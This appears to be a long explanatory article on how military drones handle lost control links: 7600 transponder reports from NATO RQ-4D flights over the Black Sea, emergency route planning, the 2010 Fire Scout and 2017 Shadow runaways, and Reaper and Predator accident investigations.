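Other countries have been slow to adopt 7400. Britain added it to its list of special codes only on 7 May 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority notice *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026). Flightradar24 reported around the same time that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, had not yet recognised the code.

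Many drones therefore still send 7600 when they lose their link. The FAA's 2016 notice named the Global Hawk as one of them, and the agency's current guidance, *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, allows the practice. A Global Hawk sending 7600 may have either a lost link or an ordinary radio fault, in which case the pilot can still fly it but can't talk to controllers.

### The RQ-4D reports from the Black Sea

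This ambiguity appears in a series of 2026 reports on the RQ-4D Phoenix, NATO's version of the Global Hawk, which flies from Sigonella in Sicily. ItaMilRadar's *NATO RQ-4D drone declares radio failure over the Black Sea* (2026) recorded one of the drones sending code 7600 on 29 April, and interpreted it as a loss of radio contact with air traffic control.

On 21 July, Балакирев (2026) reported in *Стратегический дрон-разведчик НАТО потерял связь при полете над Черным морем*, on the website of Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's news service, that an RQ-4D had lost contact while flying over the Black Sea. By then the drone was near Crete, flying in a square and still signalling a communications problem. The information came from TASS, a Russian state news agency, which cited an unnamed source in the European Union's air traffic services. VnExpress instead reported that the drone crossed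 Turkish airspace after the failure and flew to an area south of Cyprus. It may have flown to both places.

*Разведывательный беспилотник НАТО сообщил о потере связи над Черным морем* (Попов, 2026), published on the same Russian site in late August, reported that an RQ-4D had sent code 7600 and then circled for a while over neutral waters. Its source for the circling was the Telegram channel SHOT.

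Two reports in November relied on public tracking data from Flightradar24. According to VnExpress, an RQ-4D made several circuits south of Crimea on 10 November, sent code 7600, and then appeared to fly itself home. *Разведывательный дрон НАТО вновь потерял связь над Черным морем* (Колиниченко, 2026) gave TASS's version of the same event and listed earlier cases on 16 and 24 September. In *Над Черным морем пропала связь с натовским БПЛА*, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости, 2026) reported another 7600 signal off Bulgaria on 19 November. A caption calls the drone "missing", but the article describes only a communications failure.

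The circling is weak evidence of a lost link, because surveillance drones also circle during normal operations. In both November cases the drone was circling before it sent the code, so it was probably on routine surveillance. Only the July and August accounts describe circling during or after the signal, and they rely on an anonymous official and a Telegram channel.

A turn towards base is better evidence of a lost-link procedure. ItaMilRadar's *Radio failure for MAGMA* (2023) describes an RQ-4D that sent 7600, the transponder code for radio failure, over eastern Bulgaria, headed back towards base, and resumed its mission once communications returned. That looks very much like such a procedure. The flight of 10 November fits the same pattern, although a crew with a working link and a broken radio might also bring the aircraft home.

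ItaMilRadar's *A very long day for MAGMA* (2025) reports that a drone briefly transmitted 7600, the transponder code for lost communications, but continued its mission. The cause could have been a radio fault, or a link dropout shorter than the programmed delay before the drone starts its lost-link procedure.

Some of the signals were reported outside Russian state media. ItaMilRadar recorded the April case and several from earlier years, and anyone could have checked the November flights on Flightradar24. The September cases, and most of the detail about circling in July and August, come from Russian outlets, which also tend to state as fact that the drone lost its link. A 7600 code can't establish that. The operator is unlikely to confirm or deny it, since NATO does not comment on individual surveillance flights, according to the UK Defence Journal.

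There is also no good evidence that anyone was jamming the drones. VnExpress mentions electronic warfare as a possible cause of such failures, citing the public question-and-answer site Aviation Stack Exchange, but says the cause on 10 November was unknown. A single faulty aircraft wouldn't explain the series either, because the drones that sent the code in April and on 10 November had different registrations, although the flights share the callsign MAGMA10.

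## How the emergency route is written and kept up to date

A drone can't carry out an instruction as general as "return to base", so somebody has to turn it into coordinates, heights and times, load these into the aircraft, and revise them when they no longer match the flight. On a Predator or Reaper, the resulting plan is called the emergency mission. Other drones carry something similar under other names.

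### What the plan contains

The core of the plan is a list of waypoints, the positions the drone flies to in order. Each leg between them needs an altitude and a speed. Most plans add a point where the drone circles, time limits for each stage, and a place where the flight ends. This last place may be a recovery point, where a crew or an automatic system can land the drone, or a ditching point, where it can come down without hurting anyone.

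| Item | What it settles | How it can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The path over the ground | The straight line to the next waypoint now crosses a ridge or a border |
| Altitudes | Clearance from terrain and other aircraft | The drone has moved over higher ground, or a controller has changed its height |
| Speeds | Flying time and fuel use | The wind has strengthened |
| Holding point | Where the drone waits for the link | A storm has moved in, or other aircraft need the airspace |
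| Time limits | When the drone moves to the next stage | Too little fuel remains for the wait |
| Recovery or ditching point | Where the flight ends | The crew has moved, or people now occupy the site |

Changing one of these items can make another unworkable. For example, a pilot who moves the holding point 50 miles farther from base also has to check that the drone can still circle for the full time and get home.

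### Who writes it

Under U.S. Air Force rules for the Reaper, planning before every flight must cover the emergency mission, along with weather, fuel and alternative landing sites. People outside the flying crew may do the planning, but the pilot in command is ultimately responsible for it.

A Reaper can fly for longer than one crew's shift, so a pilot may take over a plan that someone else wrote for an earlier part of the flight. The rules therefore require every changeover briefing to cover the same list of items. The pilot and sensor operator hand over one at a time so someone is always watching the aircraft.

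The hourly check that the rules require is probably frequent enough for a Reaper circling over one town. But a Reaper in transit flies at about twice the Predator's 110 knots, so it could travel about 220 nautical miles between checks.

In American civil airspace, crews have less freedom to change the plan. Fern and colleagues explain that the operator and the FAA agree on a lost-link procedure for each aircraft and mission as part of the permission to fly. If a pilot updates the route in flight to suit the aircraft's new position, air traffic controllers may still expect the old one. Fern and colleagues cite incident reports of drones that changed heading unexpectedly or left their assigned altitude after losing their link.

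### The RQ-7B Shadow's procedure, step by step

The RQ-7B Shadow is much smaller than the Reaper. It weighs about 450 pounds, takes off from a catapult and has a line-of-sight radio link but no satellite link. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, an undated US military document for flights under an FAA authorization, sets out a complete lost-link plan in a few lines.

1. Before launch, the crew enters the plan into the mission planning software as part of the flight's programme.
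2. If the link fails, the aircraft waits 15 seconds for it to return.
3. The aircraft then flies straight to a single stored position, the "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". It flies at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned altitude if that is lower.
4. It circles there for up to an hour.
5. If the link is still down after an hour, the aircraft stops its engine and opens a parachute.

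Throughout, the Shadow must stay inside its assigned airspace and at least 500 feet above the ground.

Loading the plan before launch matters because a crew can't send one after the link has failed. The 15-second wait is far shorter than the one- to eight-minute delays in Fern and colleagues' simulation. A short wait makes sense for a drone that works in a small block of airspace, because after a false alarm it has only flown a short way to the holding point and back.

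The altitude in step three is set for the parachute. The termination system won't work below 500 feet above the ground or above 2,000 feet. The lower limit is presumably there because the parachute needs room to open. A Shadow that loses its link at 6,000 feet must therefore descend before it can end its flight as planned. At 2,000 feet it is at the upper limit, so a small error in its measured height could put it too high for the system to work. The engine has to stop first because it could damage the parachute.

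Using one position for both holding and ditching keeps the plan simple and avoids a long uncontrolled flight at the end. But the crew has to find a place with clear airspace above and empty ground below. The aircraft also needs enough fuel to get there and circle for an hour, which the crew should check more carefully late in a flight.

The same document has a separate procedure for losing voice contact while the crew can still steer the aircraft. The crew sends the Shadow to the same holding point and, if voice contact doesn't return, lands it with the automatic landing system. If the control station can't contact the chase plane, a second aircraft that accompanies the drone, the Shadow flies back using its "Return Home" or landing waypoints. A Shadow may therefore have several stored destinations that all have to be correct.

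### How a good plan goes out of date

A plan can become dangerous without anybody touching it, simply because the aircraft has moved.

Suppose a Predator's lost-link plan sends it to a waypoint 50 nautical miles north of its base and then home. On the way out this is harmless. Several hours later, on its way back, the Predator loses its link 20 nautical miles from the base. The waypoint is now behind it, so it flies 30 nautical miles north and then 50 south. At 110 knots the trip takes about 44 minutes instead of 11, and it comes at the end of the flight, when the aircraft has the least fuel to spare.

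The drone's path to its next waypoint can be a bigger problem than the waypoint itself. For example, a drone might climb over a 12,000-foot ridge and descend to 10,000 feet in the next valley to get better pictures. If its emergency route still sends it to a waypoint at 10,000 feet in the first valley, the direct line runs into the ridge. A bend in a border can cause a similar problem. A drone that its crew has flown around the corner of a neighbouring country can cut across that corner when it loses its link.

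Weather can make a plan unworkable even if the drone stays where it is. At 110 knots in still air, a drone takes an hour and 49 minutes to reach a base 200 nautical miles away. Against a 40-knot headwind, it takes two hours and 51 minutes, so a fuel reserve calculated for calm air may not be enough to get it home. Thunderstorms or ice along the route may also force a change, because nobody will be steering the drone around them.

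The home position can be wrong. A unit may move to a new site and forget to replace the old coordinates, or a drone may take off from one base with orders to land at another. Ships are especially difficult because they keep moving. At 15 knots, a ship is 45 nautical miles from its starting point after three hours, so a drone that returns to the stored coordinates will have nowhere to land.

An old home position is dangerous because a drone can detect the lost link, follow its plan correctly and still fly to the wrong place. Planning software could catch the worst of these errors by comparing the stored home position with the launch site. For example, a Shadow's radio reaches about 77 miles, so a recovery point hundreds of miles from its control station is almost certainly a mistake.

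Updating the plan often can address these problems, but updating has its own risks. The crew of the Predator lost in March 2016 missed a waypoint update, and the console froze when the pilot tried to enter it late. In May 2017, a Reaper crew's update failed to reach the aircraft. When this happens, the new plan may look complete in the cockpit while the aircraft still carries the old one.

A plan can change even after it reaches the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force report on the Predator lost in January 2016, failing computer memory probably corrupted the emergency mission, which the aircraft had loaded by itself after the first warnings appeared. The crew could not have prevented this by writing the route more carefully. Reading the stored plan back and comparing it with the original might have revealed the error, but the crew was already losing its instrument readings and would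 have had little time to send a correction.

### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

Sometimes an aircraft doesn't follow its stored plan even though the plan is sound. This seems to have happened on 2 August 2010 to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy.

The Navy was testing six unmanned helicopters in Maryland. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, one of them was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the Patuxent River naval air station. The operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land.

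Instead, the helicopter flew away from the base. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports Navy captain Tim Dunigan as saying that it travelled 23 miles north and northwest, into restricted airspace. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it was flying at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the zone that protects the capital.

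Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that the helicopter was out of control for about 20 minutes, which implies a speed of roughly 70 miles an hour. The title is an exaggeration, because the helicopter was still about 40 miles from the city when the crew turned it back. At that speed, it would have taken about another 35 minutes to reach the city on a direct course.

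The FAA and the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US and Canadian organisation that guards the continent's airspace, were alerted to the flight. No conflicts with other aircraft were reported. The operators moved to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. They could do this because the helicopter was still within radio range, which it might not have been much later.

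The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that "allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". By that account, the fault was in how the aircraft carried out the plan, not in the waypoints. The Register adds that the error combined with something a user did. If so, the fault may have appeared only after an unusual sequence of events, like the display selections that froze the Predator console in 2016.

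The Navy stopped flying its Fire Scouts, restricted how crews could operate them, and wrote a software change to correct the anomaly. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy hoped to resume flights in early September. The date slipped to 20 September, and the flights moved from Webster Field to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). Whatever the reason for the move, any further runaway would start far from Washington.

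The Navy also pointed out that its MQ-8Bs had flown for more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link procedure works, because most of its software does nothing while the link is working. A better test is to cut the link deliberately over empty land, at different stages of a flight, and see whether the aircraft comes back.

### The Shadow that flew to Colorado, 2017

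The Fire Scout's crew got it back within half an hour. The Army lost a Shadow for nine days.

Soldiers from Joint Base Lewis-McChord, in Washington state, launched the aircraft, an RQ-7Bv2 Shadow worth about $1.5 million, on 31 January 2017 during training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. Stars and Stripes reported that it lost its connection with the ground crew soon after leaving the catapult and flew essentially the whole way out of the Army's control.

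A search of the area found nothing, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. On 9 February a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, in the mountains west of Denver.

Radar data from the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, shows most of the route. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, made a sharp 90-degree turn, and continued north over the Gila National Forest. The radar lost it among mountains near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes and about 400 miles. Evergreen was another 232 miles away, for a total of 632 miles.

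The Shadow's 77-mile range is the reach of its radio, not how far it can fly on its fuel. At the radar track's average speed of about 77 miles an hour, the last 232 miles would have taken three hours, making the whole flight a little over eight hours. A Shadow can stay in the air for eight or nine hours, so it may well have flown until it ran out of fuel. Strong winds from the southwest that day could also have helped it along.

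The drone's failure to turn back is much harder to explain. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on drone policy, told Stars and Stripes that a Shadow's software can return it to its launch point after a lost link. This one didn't return, which raised the possibility that its emergency programming had failed. Scharre thought it reasonable to suppose that the aircraft had "kept flying on the heading in whichever direction it was pointed last".

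That explanation fits the long northward leg but not the sharp turn in New Mexico, because an aircraft holding its last heading shouldn't turn 90 degrees. The Shadow may have been following a stored instruction, perhaps a wrong one, or a fault may have changed its course. Missing or incorrect waypoints could explain the flight about as well as broken software, and the radar track alone isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

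The Army declined for weeks to give details while it investigated. Textron Systems, the manufacturer, cited the investigation when it refused to discuss the aircraft's capabilities. The Army does not appear to have published a cause since.

Under the plan in *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, which the crew may not have been using, the Shadow would have left for its holding point after 15 seconds, circled for an hour, and come down by parachute close to where it started. The document also lists leaving the assigned area, when the crew cannot intervene, as grounds for opening the parachute automatically.

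The altitude limit could have prevented that safeguard from working. John Henderson of the Civil Air Patrol said the Shadow must have flown at 12,000 feet or higher to clear the mountains. Over the lower ground between the mountains, it would have been thousands of feet above the parachute's 2,000-foot ceiling. If the 2017 aircraft had the same limit, whatever kept it from descending would also have prevented it from ending its flight.

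If a drone runs away, the procedure also says the crew must tell the agencies controlling the airspace its last known position, altitude and direction, and how long its fuel will last. Fuel matters most if nobody has seen a crash. A Shadow with eight hours' fuel, flying at the speed on the radar track, could be anywhere within about 600 miles, but the Army first searched only the area around Fort Huachuca.

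## Losing the link during take-off and landing

A drone that loses its link on a runway has only a few seconds to either stop or fly, while one at 13,000 feet has time to circle. Whether stopping or flying is better depends on what the drone was doing when the signal failed.

When a drone loses its link during take-off, the reason to continue rather than brake gets stronger as the drone speeds up. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a drone needs about two and a half times as much runway to stop at 80 knots as at 50, and it has less runway left. Airline pilots similarly calculate a speed before each take-off above which they keep going even if an engine fails.

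After touchdown, stopping is usually better than taking off again, because the drone is already slowing down with its throttle at idle. To take off, it would have to accelerate on the remaining runway, and then someone would have to land it again over a link that has just failed. Stopping is also risky, because something must keep the aircraft straight while it brakes.

### What the Reaper does

The Reaper's software doesn't distinguish between take-off and landing. If the uplink fails while the aircraft is moving fast enough on the runway, the aircraft tries to take off, even if it has just landed. The Air Force calls this "high-speed lost-link logic". According to the U.S. Air Force report on the Kanoya accident, it is meant to get the aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings, regain the link, and go to a recovery location if necessary, all without a pilot.

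According to AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, the lost-link logic acts when the aircraft is moving faster than 50 knots and detects no uplink.

1. A short "arming time" passes without the uplink returning.
2. The engine goes to full power, and the autopilot raises the nose for take-off.
3. The aircraft climbs to a preset altitude on a preset heading, usually the runway's.
4. It starts its emergency mission.

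If the uplink returns at any point, the sequence stops. An aircraft that was flying automatically before the failure continues to do so, but one that the pilot was flying by hand immediately responds to the control levers again.

### Two take-offs that left the runway

The older Predator used similar logic, with a threshold of 40 knots. It set full power and held the runway heading but centred the nose wheel, which left only the rudder for steering. The U.S. Air Force report on the Predator that swerved during take-off in April 2015 shows how little the rudder alone can correct.

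The radio trouble began before the aircraft moved. Every Predator starts up on the same default frequency, and this pilot didn't switch to an assigned one soon afterwards, as pilots are supposed to. Two other ground antennas nearby were transmitting, one on the same frequency and the other one megahertz away, although the flight manual calls for a gap of at least five megahertz. The crew's transmitter was also producing less than 1% of its normal power, which was enough to pass the link test and taxi to the runway but not to get through the interference during take-off.

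The uplink failed just after the Predator passed 40 knots, and the pilot called for the emergency procedure, whose only step is to turn off the ground transmitter. In a mission crew, the pilot does this from an on-screen menu, but in a launch crew, the sensor operator has to stand up and flip a switch. The pilot had to call for the procedure three times and tell the sensor operator to get up. The sensor operator had spent about 97% of his flying hours with mission crews, and this was his first unsupervised launch and recovery flight.

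About eight seconds passed between the start of the lost-link logic and the switch going off. The uplink briefly returned during that time, carrying an idle throttle setting and the right rudder command that made the aircraft swerve. When the signal failed again, the logic restored full power and centred the nose wheel, but the Predator was now pointing about 30 degrees away from the runway's direction. At 50 knots, a drone moving at that angle gets from the middle of a 150-foot-wide runway to its edge in under two seconds. The Predator ran onto rough ground and lost its landing gear and tails. The damage came to $4.66 million.

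The software did what its designers intended both times the link failed. According to the investigating officer, the wrong frequency, the weak transmitter and the slow response were contributing factors. But the design also had a gap, because the software kept trying to take off when the aircraft was no longer pointing down the runway.

On 13 June 2021, a Reaper from Cannon Air Force Base, New Mexico, was taking off from a base in the US Central Command area when its crew lost the downlink. Air Force Special Operations Command reports that the aircraft had been pulling to the left during its take-off run and that the pilot had been correcting this. The software continued the take-off without the crew, but the pull went uncorrected, and the Reaper ran off the left side of the runway before it could lift off.

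A lost downlink doesn't trigger the logic by itself, so the uplink must have stopped too, either because it failed or because the crew switched off the transmitter. In either case, the software continued the take-off as designed. AFSOC's account contains no sign that another transmitter interfered, and the pilot's steering was correct for as long as it reached the aircraft. The accident therefore looks mostly like a limit of the design, because the logic can supply full power at once but can't necessarily replace a pilot who is actively holding the aircraft straight.

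### Two crews on one frequency in Kuwait

The landing accident at Ali Al Salem Air Base, Kuwait, on 24 September 2020 happened when two Reaper crews used the same line-of-sight frequency. The first Reaper had touched down at about 7:33 in the morning and was still rolling when a crew from another unit tried to launch the second. That crew's transmission caused the first aircraft to lose its uplink, and it began an uncontrolled turn to the left.

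The Reaper's engine then tried to reach full power for take-off, "in accordance with built-in lost link procedures", according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which released the findings. The aircraft left the paved surface and stopped on the ground. The command describes the lost signal as a satellite uplink, probably by mistake, because the interference was on the line-of-sight frequency that launch crews use.

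The investigation board named the other unit's improper use of the frequency as one of the causes. The base's frequency plan had changed, but the unit kept launching and landing aircraft on a channel it should no longer have been using. The radio interference therefore resulted from human error, though not by the crew of the aircraft that crashed.

The software again worked as intended, but applying full power here is hard to defend. The Reaper had finished its flight and was veering toward the edge of the runway with nobody steering it. Full power could help only if the aircraft straightened out and reached flying speed before it got to the edge. It might well have left the runway at idle too, but more slowly.

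### Thirty-three seconds at Kanoya

At Kanoya, on 22 August 2023, the Reaper got back into the air. The crew had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot took over and landed it manually. The touchdown was normal.

| Seconds after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot pulls the throttle to idle, and the aircraft starts to slow |
| 3 | The uplink fails, and the lost-link logic starts a take-off |
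| 12 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 18 | The uplink returns, and the engine drops to idle |
| 22 | The aircraft reaches its highest point and begins to sink in a stall |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and raises the nose steeply |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The link was down for only 15 seconds, which would hardly matter at cruising height. The crew could see the aircraft going around but didn't realise that the lost-link logic was flying it. They had those 15 seconds to push the throttle forward or switch off the transmitter. After the link came back, they had control for another 11 seconds before the pilot moved the throttle. By then the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings had lost lift because they met the air at too steep an angle. Pulling the nose up made this worse.

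The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper and was qualified to instruct launch and recovery crews. The cockpit recording shows that he knew switching off the transmitter was an option, and crews discussed the procedure before every departure and arrival.

Worn or damaged equipment caused the radio failure, and there was no evidence that another transmission interfered. Technicians had replaced the aircraft's upper antenna ten days earlier because of a weak signal. The day before the accident, a fault report described the antenna as slow to turn towards the ground station, causing lost links, but the antenna passed its checks. General Atomics later found that a cable to this antenna had a damaged connector and was close to complete failure. This had forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement poorly suited to landing. The ground antenna was misaligned and its fibre-optic connection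 was degraded. The company could not determine why the uplink came back.

The investigating officer found two causes: the loss of the uplink, and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around. He also found that the poor condition of the link, the overlooked warning and the pilot's excessive pull on the controls contributed, but he cited no cause or contributing factor related to the design.

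The crew made a mistake, but the software's design made it easy to make and seems to deserve part of the blame. The software did what its designers intended, but two of their choices turned a short dropout into a $21.5 million loss. They had it take off again after a successful landing, and they had it hand control straight back to levers that were still set for stopping. The second problem would not have arisen if the automatic system had been landing the aircraft, as the crew had planned, because a returning uplink doesn't cancel automatic flight.

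### When switching off the transmitter is the mistake

An accident seven months before Kanoya shows why crews should not be told to switch off the transmitter whenever something goes wrong near the ground, even though Kanoya might seem to support that advice.

On 18 January 2023, contractors were launching a borrowed Air Force Reaper at Victorville, California. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reports that they had missed an incorrect reading during their checks. The gauge for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, showed between 6.5 and 7 degrees instead of minus 1. The incorrect reading set off warnings as the aircraft gathered speed. The sensor operator called for the crew to abandon the take-off, but the Reaper had already reached 78 knots, the speed at which the pilot was due to lift off.

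After the Reaper left the ground, the pilot told the sensor operator to "Kill the GDT", the ground data terminal that carries the link. The aircraft rose no higher than 18 feet. It fell back onto the runway and veered left, and its landing gear collapsed, causing $16.1 million of damage. Air Combat Command attributed the crash to pilot error that cut the crew's connection too close to the runway.

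Investigators recreated the situation in a simulator with the link intact. The aircraft still stalled and landed hard, but the crew could steer it to a stop on the runway.

Unlike at Kanoya, the link at Victorville was working. Switching off a working link removes the pilot's control and leaves the lost-link logic to fly the aircraft, but that logic does nothing until its arming time has passed. The aircraft was at 18 feet and close to a stall, so there was probably no time for that delay.

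### What changed afterwards

The known changes after Kanoya concern crews and maintenance. On 29 September 2023 the Kyushu Defense Bureau, a regional office of Japan's defence ministry, told local officials that US forces had tested the aircraft, control stations and communications equipment, including in taxi trials, and had found no structural defect that affected safety. US forces had also adjusted the landing procedure and given crews extra simulator training. The bureau listed no change to the lost-link logic.

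Reapers at Kanoya resumed flying on 5 October, Jiji Press reported. The Air Force did not appoint the officer who wrote the public accident report until the following May, and he finished the investigation in May 2025.

The U.S. Air Force operations manual for the Reaper lists new guidance on automatic take-off and landing, and on preventing crews from using each other's frequencies, which caused the Kuwait accident. Wider use of the automatic system should make an accident like the one at Kanoya less likely, though crews will still have to land by hand when an approach goes wrong, as it did there.

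Changing the software to recognise a landing could go further. At Kanoya the throttle was at idle, the aircraft was slowing, and its wheels had touched the runway three seconds earlier, which together are good evidence of a landing. An idle throttle would also identify a take-off that the crew had just abandoned, perhaps because of a failing engine. If the link dropped at that moment, the present logic could force the aircraft into the air.

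The harder part is making the aircraft stop without a pilot. It would have to brake evenly and hold the centreline, and the drones in Kuwait and at the 2021 take-off were both veering left when control was lost. The automatic landing system presumably does some of this already. If it can do so without a link, stopping by default looks better than taking off again, at least when enough runway remains. Near the end of a short runway, or after a bounce that puts the aircraft back in the air, flying may still be safer.

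## When one fault disables both the link and the fallback

The Reaper at Kanoya could still fly when its radio failed. A lost-link procedure depends on this because the aircraft needs electrical power, a running engine, working flight controls and a reliable position fix to follow its stored route. A fire or lightning strike can cut the link and take these away at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. To the crew, this may look like an ordinary lost link even when the aircraft is already falling.

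A drone is much more likely to lose both its link and its fallback if one fault can disable both. Suppose a drone permanently loses its link once in 1,000 flights, and its emergency mission fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 flights. But if a fifth of the permanent link losses come from a fault that also leaves the aircraft unable to fly its emergency mission, they coincide about once in 5,000 flights, or 20 times as often. Better waypoints would barely improve that figure, because an aircraft with such a fault can't reach them.

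The longer an outage lasts, the more likely it is that the aircraft is crippled. Suppose that out of 1,000 outages, five come from crippled aircraft and never end, and ten of the others last longer than five minutes. When the link first drops, the chance that the aircraft is crippled is 1 in 200. After five minutes, only 15 outages are still going, so the chance is 1 in 3. The real figures aren't public, but this is presumably why Predator crews start to fear for an aircraft after three to five minutes.

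### Eight losses

| Date | Aircraft | Last known state | Official cause | Did it fly its emergency mission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2009 | Predator | Return link lost | Undetermined | Not stated |
| 5 June 2011 | Predator | Out of control near a thunderstorm | Lightning | Never reached its base |
| 10 July 2011 | Predator | Level flight, 20 nautical miles from its base | Undetermined | No, according to the manufacturer |
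| 18 September 2012 | Predator | Crashed shortly after losing its link | Undetermined, possibly a loss of power | Not stated |
| 18 May 2015 | Reaper | Descending in a steep left turn | Direct or nearby lightning strike | Not stated |
| 22 June 2015 | Predator | Engine stopped and on fire | Fuel leak | No, the damage prevented it |
| 21 August 2017 | Predator | Normal flight at 13,000 feet | Failed control module | No evidence that it tried |
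| 4 September 2017 | Predator | Normal flight at 13,000 feet | Lost link, for unknown reasons | Unknown |

### A fire on camera

In the June 2015 accident, the crew saw the fault develop before the link failed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 06-3160*, the Predator was climbing at full throttle at 05:37 Greenwich Mean Time when its fuel pressure fell from 60 to 14 pounds per square inch in six seconds. The engine began to slow, and the pilot turned back towards the launch base. About three minutes later, the pilot noticed the engine had stopped and asked the sensor operator to turn the camera around. It showed a motionless propeller and flames from the engine compartment.

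The link failed nineteen seconds later. One last update got through, showing that the aircraft was in a turn nobody had commanded and that a motor that moved one of the tail surfaces had failed.

General Atomics concluded that leaking fuel had caught fire, destroyed wiring and other components, and most likely cut the data link. Maintenance staff had installed a replacement engine the day before, but without the wreckage the company couldn't determine why the fuel leaked. The investigating officer found that the damage had also prevented the Predator from flying its emergency mission.

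The crew knew all this only because the fire reached the link last. If it had burned through the link's wiring first, they would have seen a frozen picture and readings that looked normal.

### Lightning

Lightning can disable both the link and the fallback at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3204* covers the loss of a Predator on 5 June 2011 while it was supporting troops in a firefight northeast of Jalalabad, Afghanistan. The aircraft was at about 23,000 feet, in cloud near thunderstorms. An earlier pilot had asked to descend into clear air, but controllers refused because other aircraft were operating just below.

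The link failed at 12:18. The logs show that the aircraft's 28-volt supply dropped to 22 volts and that every node of its main control module stopped communicating at the same moment. General Atomics knew of two earlier lightning strikes on Predators with very similar effects. About 90 seconds after the link failed, a brief burst of data reached the cockpit and showed the aircraft out of control. The logs record a fall of 16,500 feet in 136 seconds.

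The emergency mission called for the Predator to circle for about 30 minutes and then return to Jalalabad, where it was due at 14:38. Without that brief burst of data, the crew might have waited more than two hours for an aircraft that had probably hit the ground within minutes. A surveillance plane went to look for the Predator but couldn't reach the location because of the storm.

The Reaper lost over Afghanistan on 18 May 2015 also flew into a cloud that concealed lightning. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 11-4129*, the aircraft stopped responding to commands at 11:55 and entered a steep descending turn. The return link worked intermittently for another four minutes, so the crew saw some of the descent. Muting the command link to trigger the emergency mission would probably not have helped, because that mission needs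 the same flight controls.

Reaper pilots must stay 25 nautical miles away from known thunderstorms. This distance is their main protection, because the aircraft has no weather radar and no built-in defence against lightning. But a thundercloud over the Afghan mountains can grow from 8,000 to 40,000 feet in less than 15 minutes, and a crew with a narrow camera view may not see it developing.

The Reaper routes its commands through its Redundant Control Module. At 11:55 the module's memory failed, along with many of the network nodes that carry commands to the flight controls. Duplicate parts protect well against one part wearing out, but much less well against lightning, which can reach the original and the spare together.

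### A control module that the link and the fallback share

On the Predator, the equivalent part is the Primary Control Module, which contains the flight computer. If it fails, the aircraft can lose both its communications and its ability to fly a stored route.

This explains why the Predator that crashed in the US Central Command area on 21 August 2017 apparently never started its emergency mission. It had been flying normally for about 90 minutes when the link failed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 02-3100*. The crew was still looking for the fault when radar controllers reported that the aircraft had crashed. Troops recovered the wreckage, and the control module behaved inconsistently when General Atomics tested it. The company's analysts blamed an intermittent fault in the module's processor or possibly a failed circuit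 board.

Technicians had installed the module six days earlier to replace one that malfunctioned during routine checks. General Atomics thought shipping or storage had probably damaged the new one. The investigating officer agreed that the module had failed but disagreed with this explanation, because the aircraft had passed its checks and flown for 90 minutes, and because the technician who installed the module contradicted the company's account. His objection isn't conclusive, since an intermittent fault can easily go undetected through a check and 90 minutes of flight, but the manufacturer had an obvious interest in concluding that the fault arose after delivery.

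A module failure can also trigger the wrong default behaviour. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), an electrical failure in the module of a Predator near Balad, Iraq, cut all communications on 22 February 2009. The aircraft automatically began a programmed flight termination and shut down its engine.

A second module might have saved some of these aircraft, but only if it had its own power supply, because two modules on the same power line can fail together. The U.S. Air Force attributed another Predator loss, in April 2009, to a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit in the 28-volt power lines.

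### The Predator that disappeared in September 2017

Two weeks after that module failure, another Predator vanished, and investigators never established why. The U.S. Air Force report describes in detail what happened until the link failed.

On 4 September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission, the aircraft was flying normally at 13,000 feet, and clear skies were forecast. A new crew took over in the cockpit the previous crew had been using. The pilot had 2,065 hours on the Predator and the sensor operator had 1,933.

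Within a minute, at about 17:01 Greenwich Mean Time, the crew lost the video and the command link. Following the checklist didn't restore either one, and neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could definitely locate the Predator along its emergency route. It didn't return to base, and nobody had found any wreckage when the investigation ended 15 months later.

The Air Force did not appoint an investigating officer until July 2018. By then he had little evidence except the cockpit's data logs and the memories of the people involved. Maintenance staff had inspected the cockpit and found nothing wrong. The aircraft had flown 25,002 hours, but its inspections were up to date and its records contained no relevant faults. The officer wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to determine the chain of events beyond the lost link". The report became public in January 2019, according to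 Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019).

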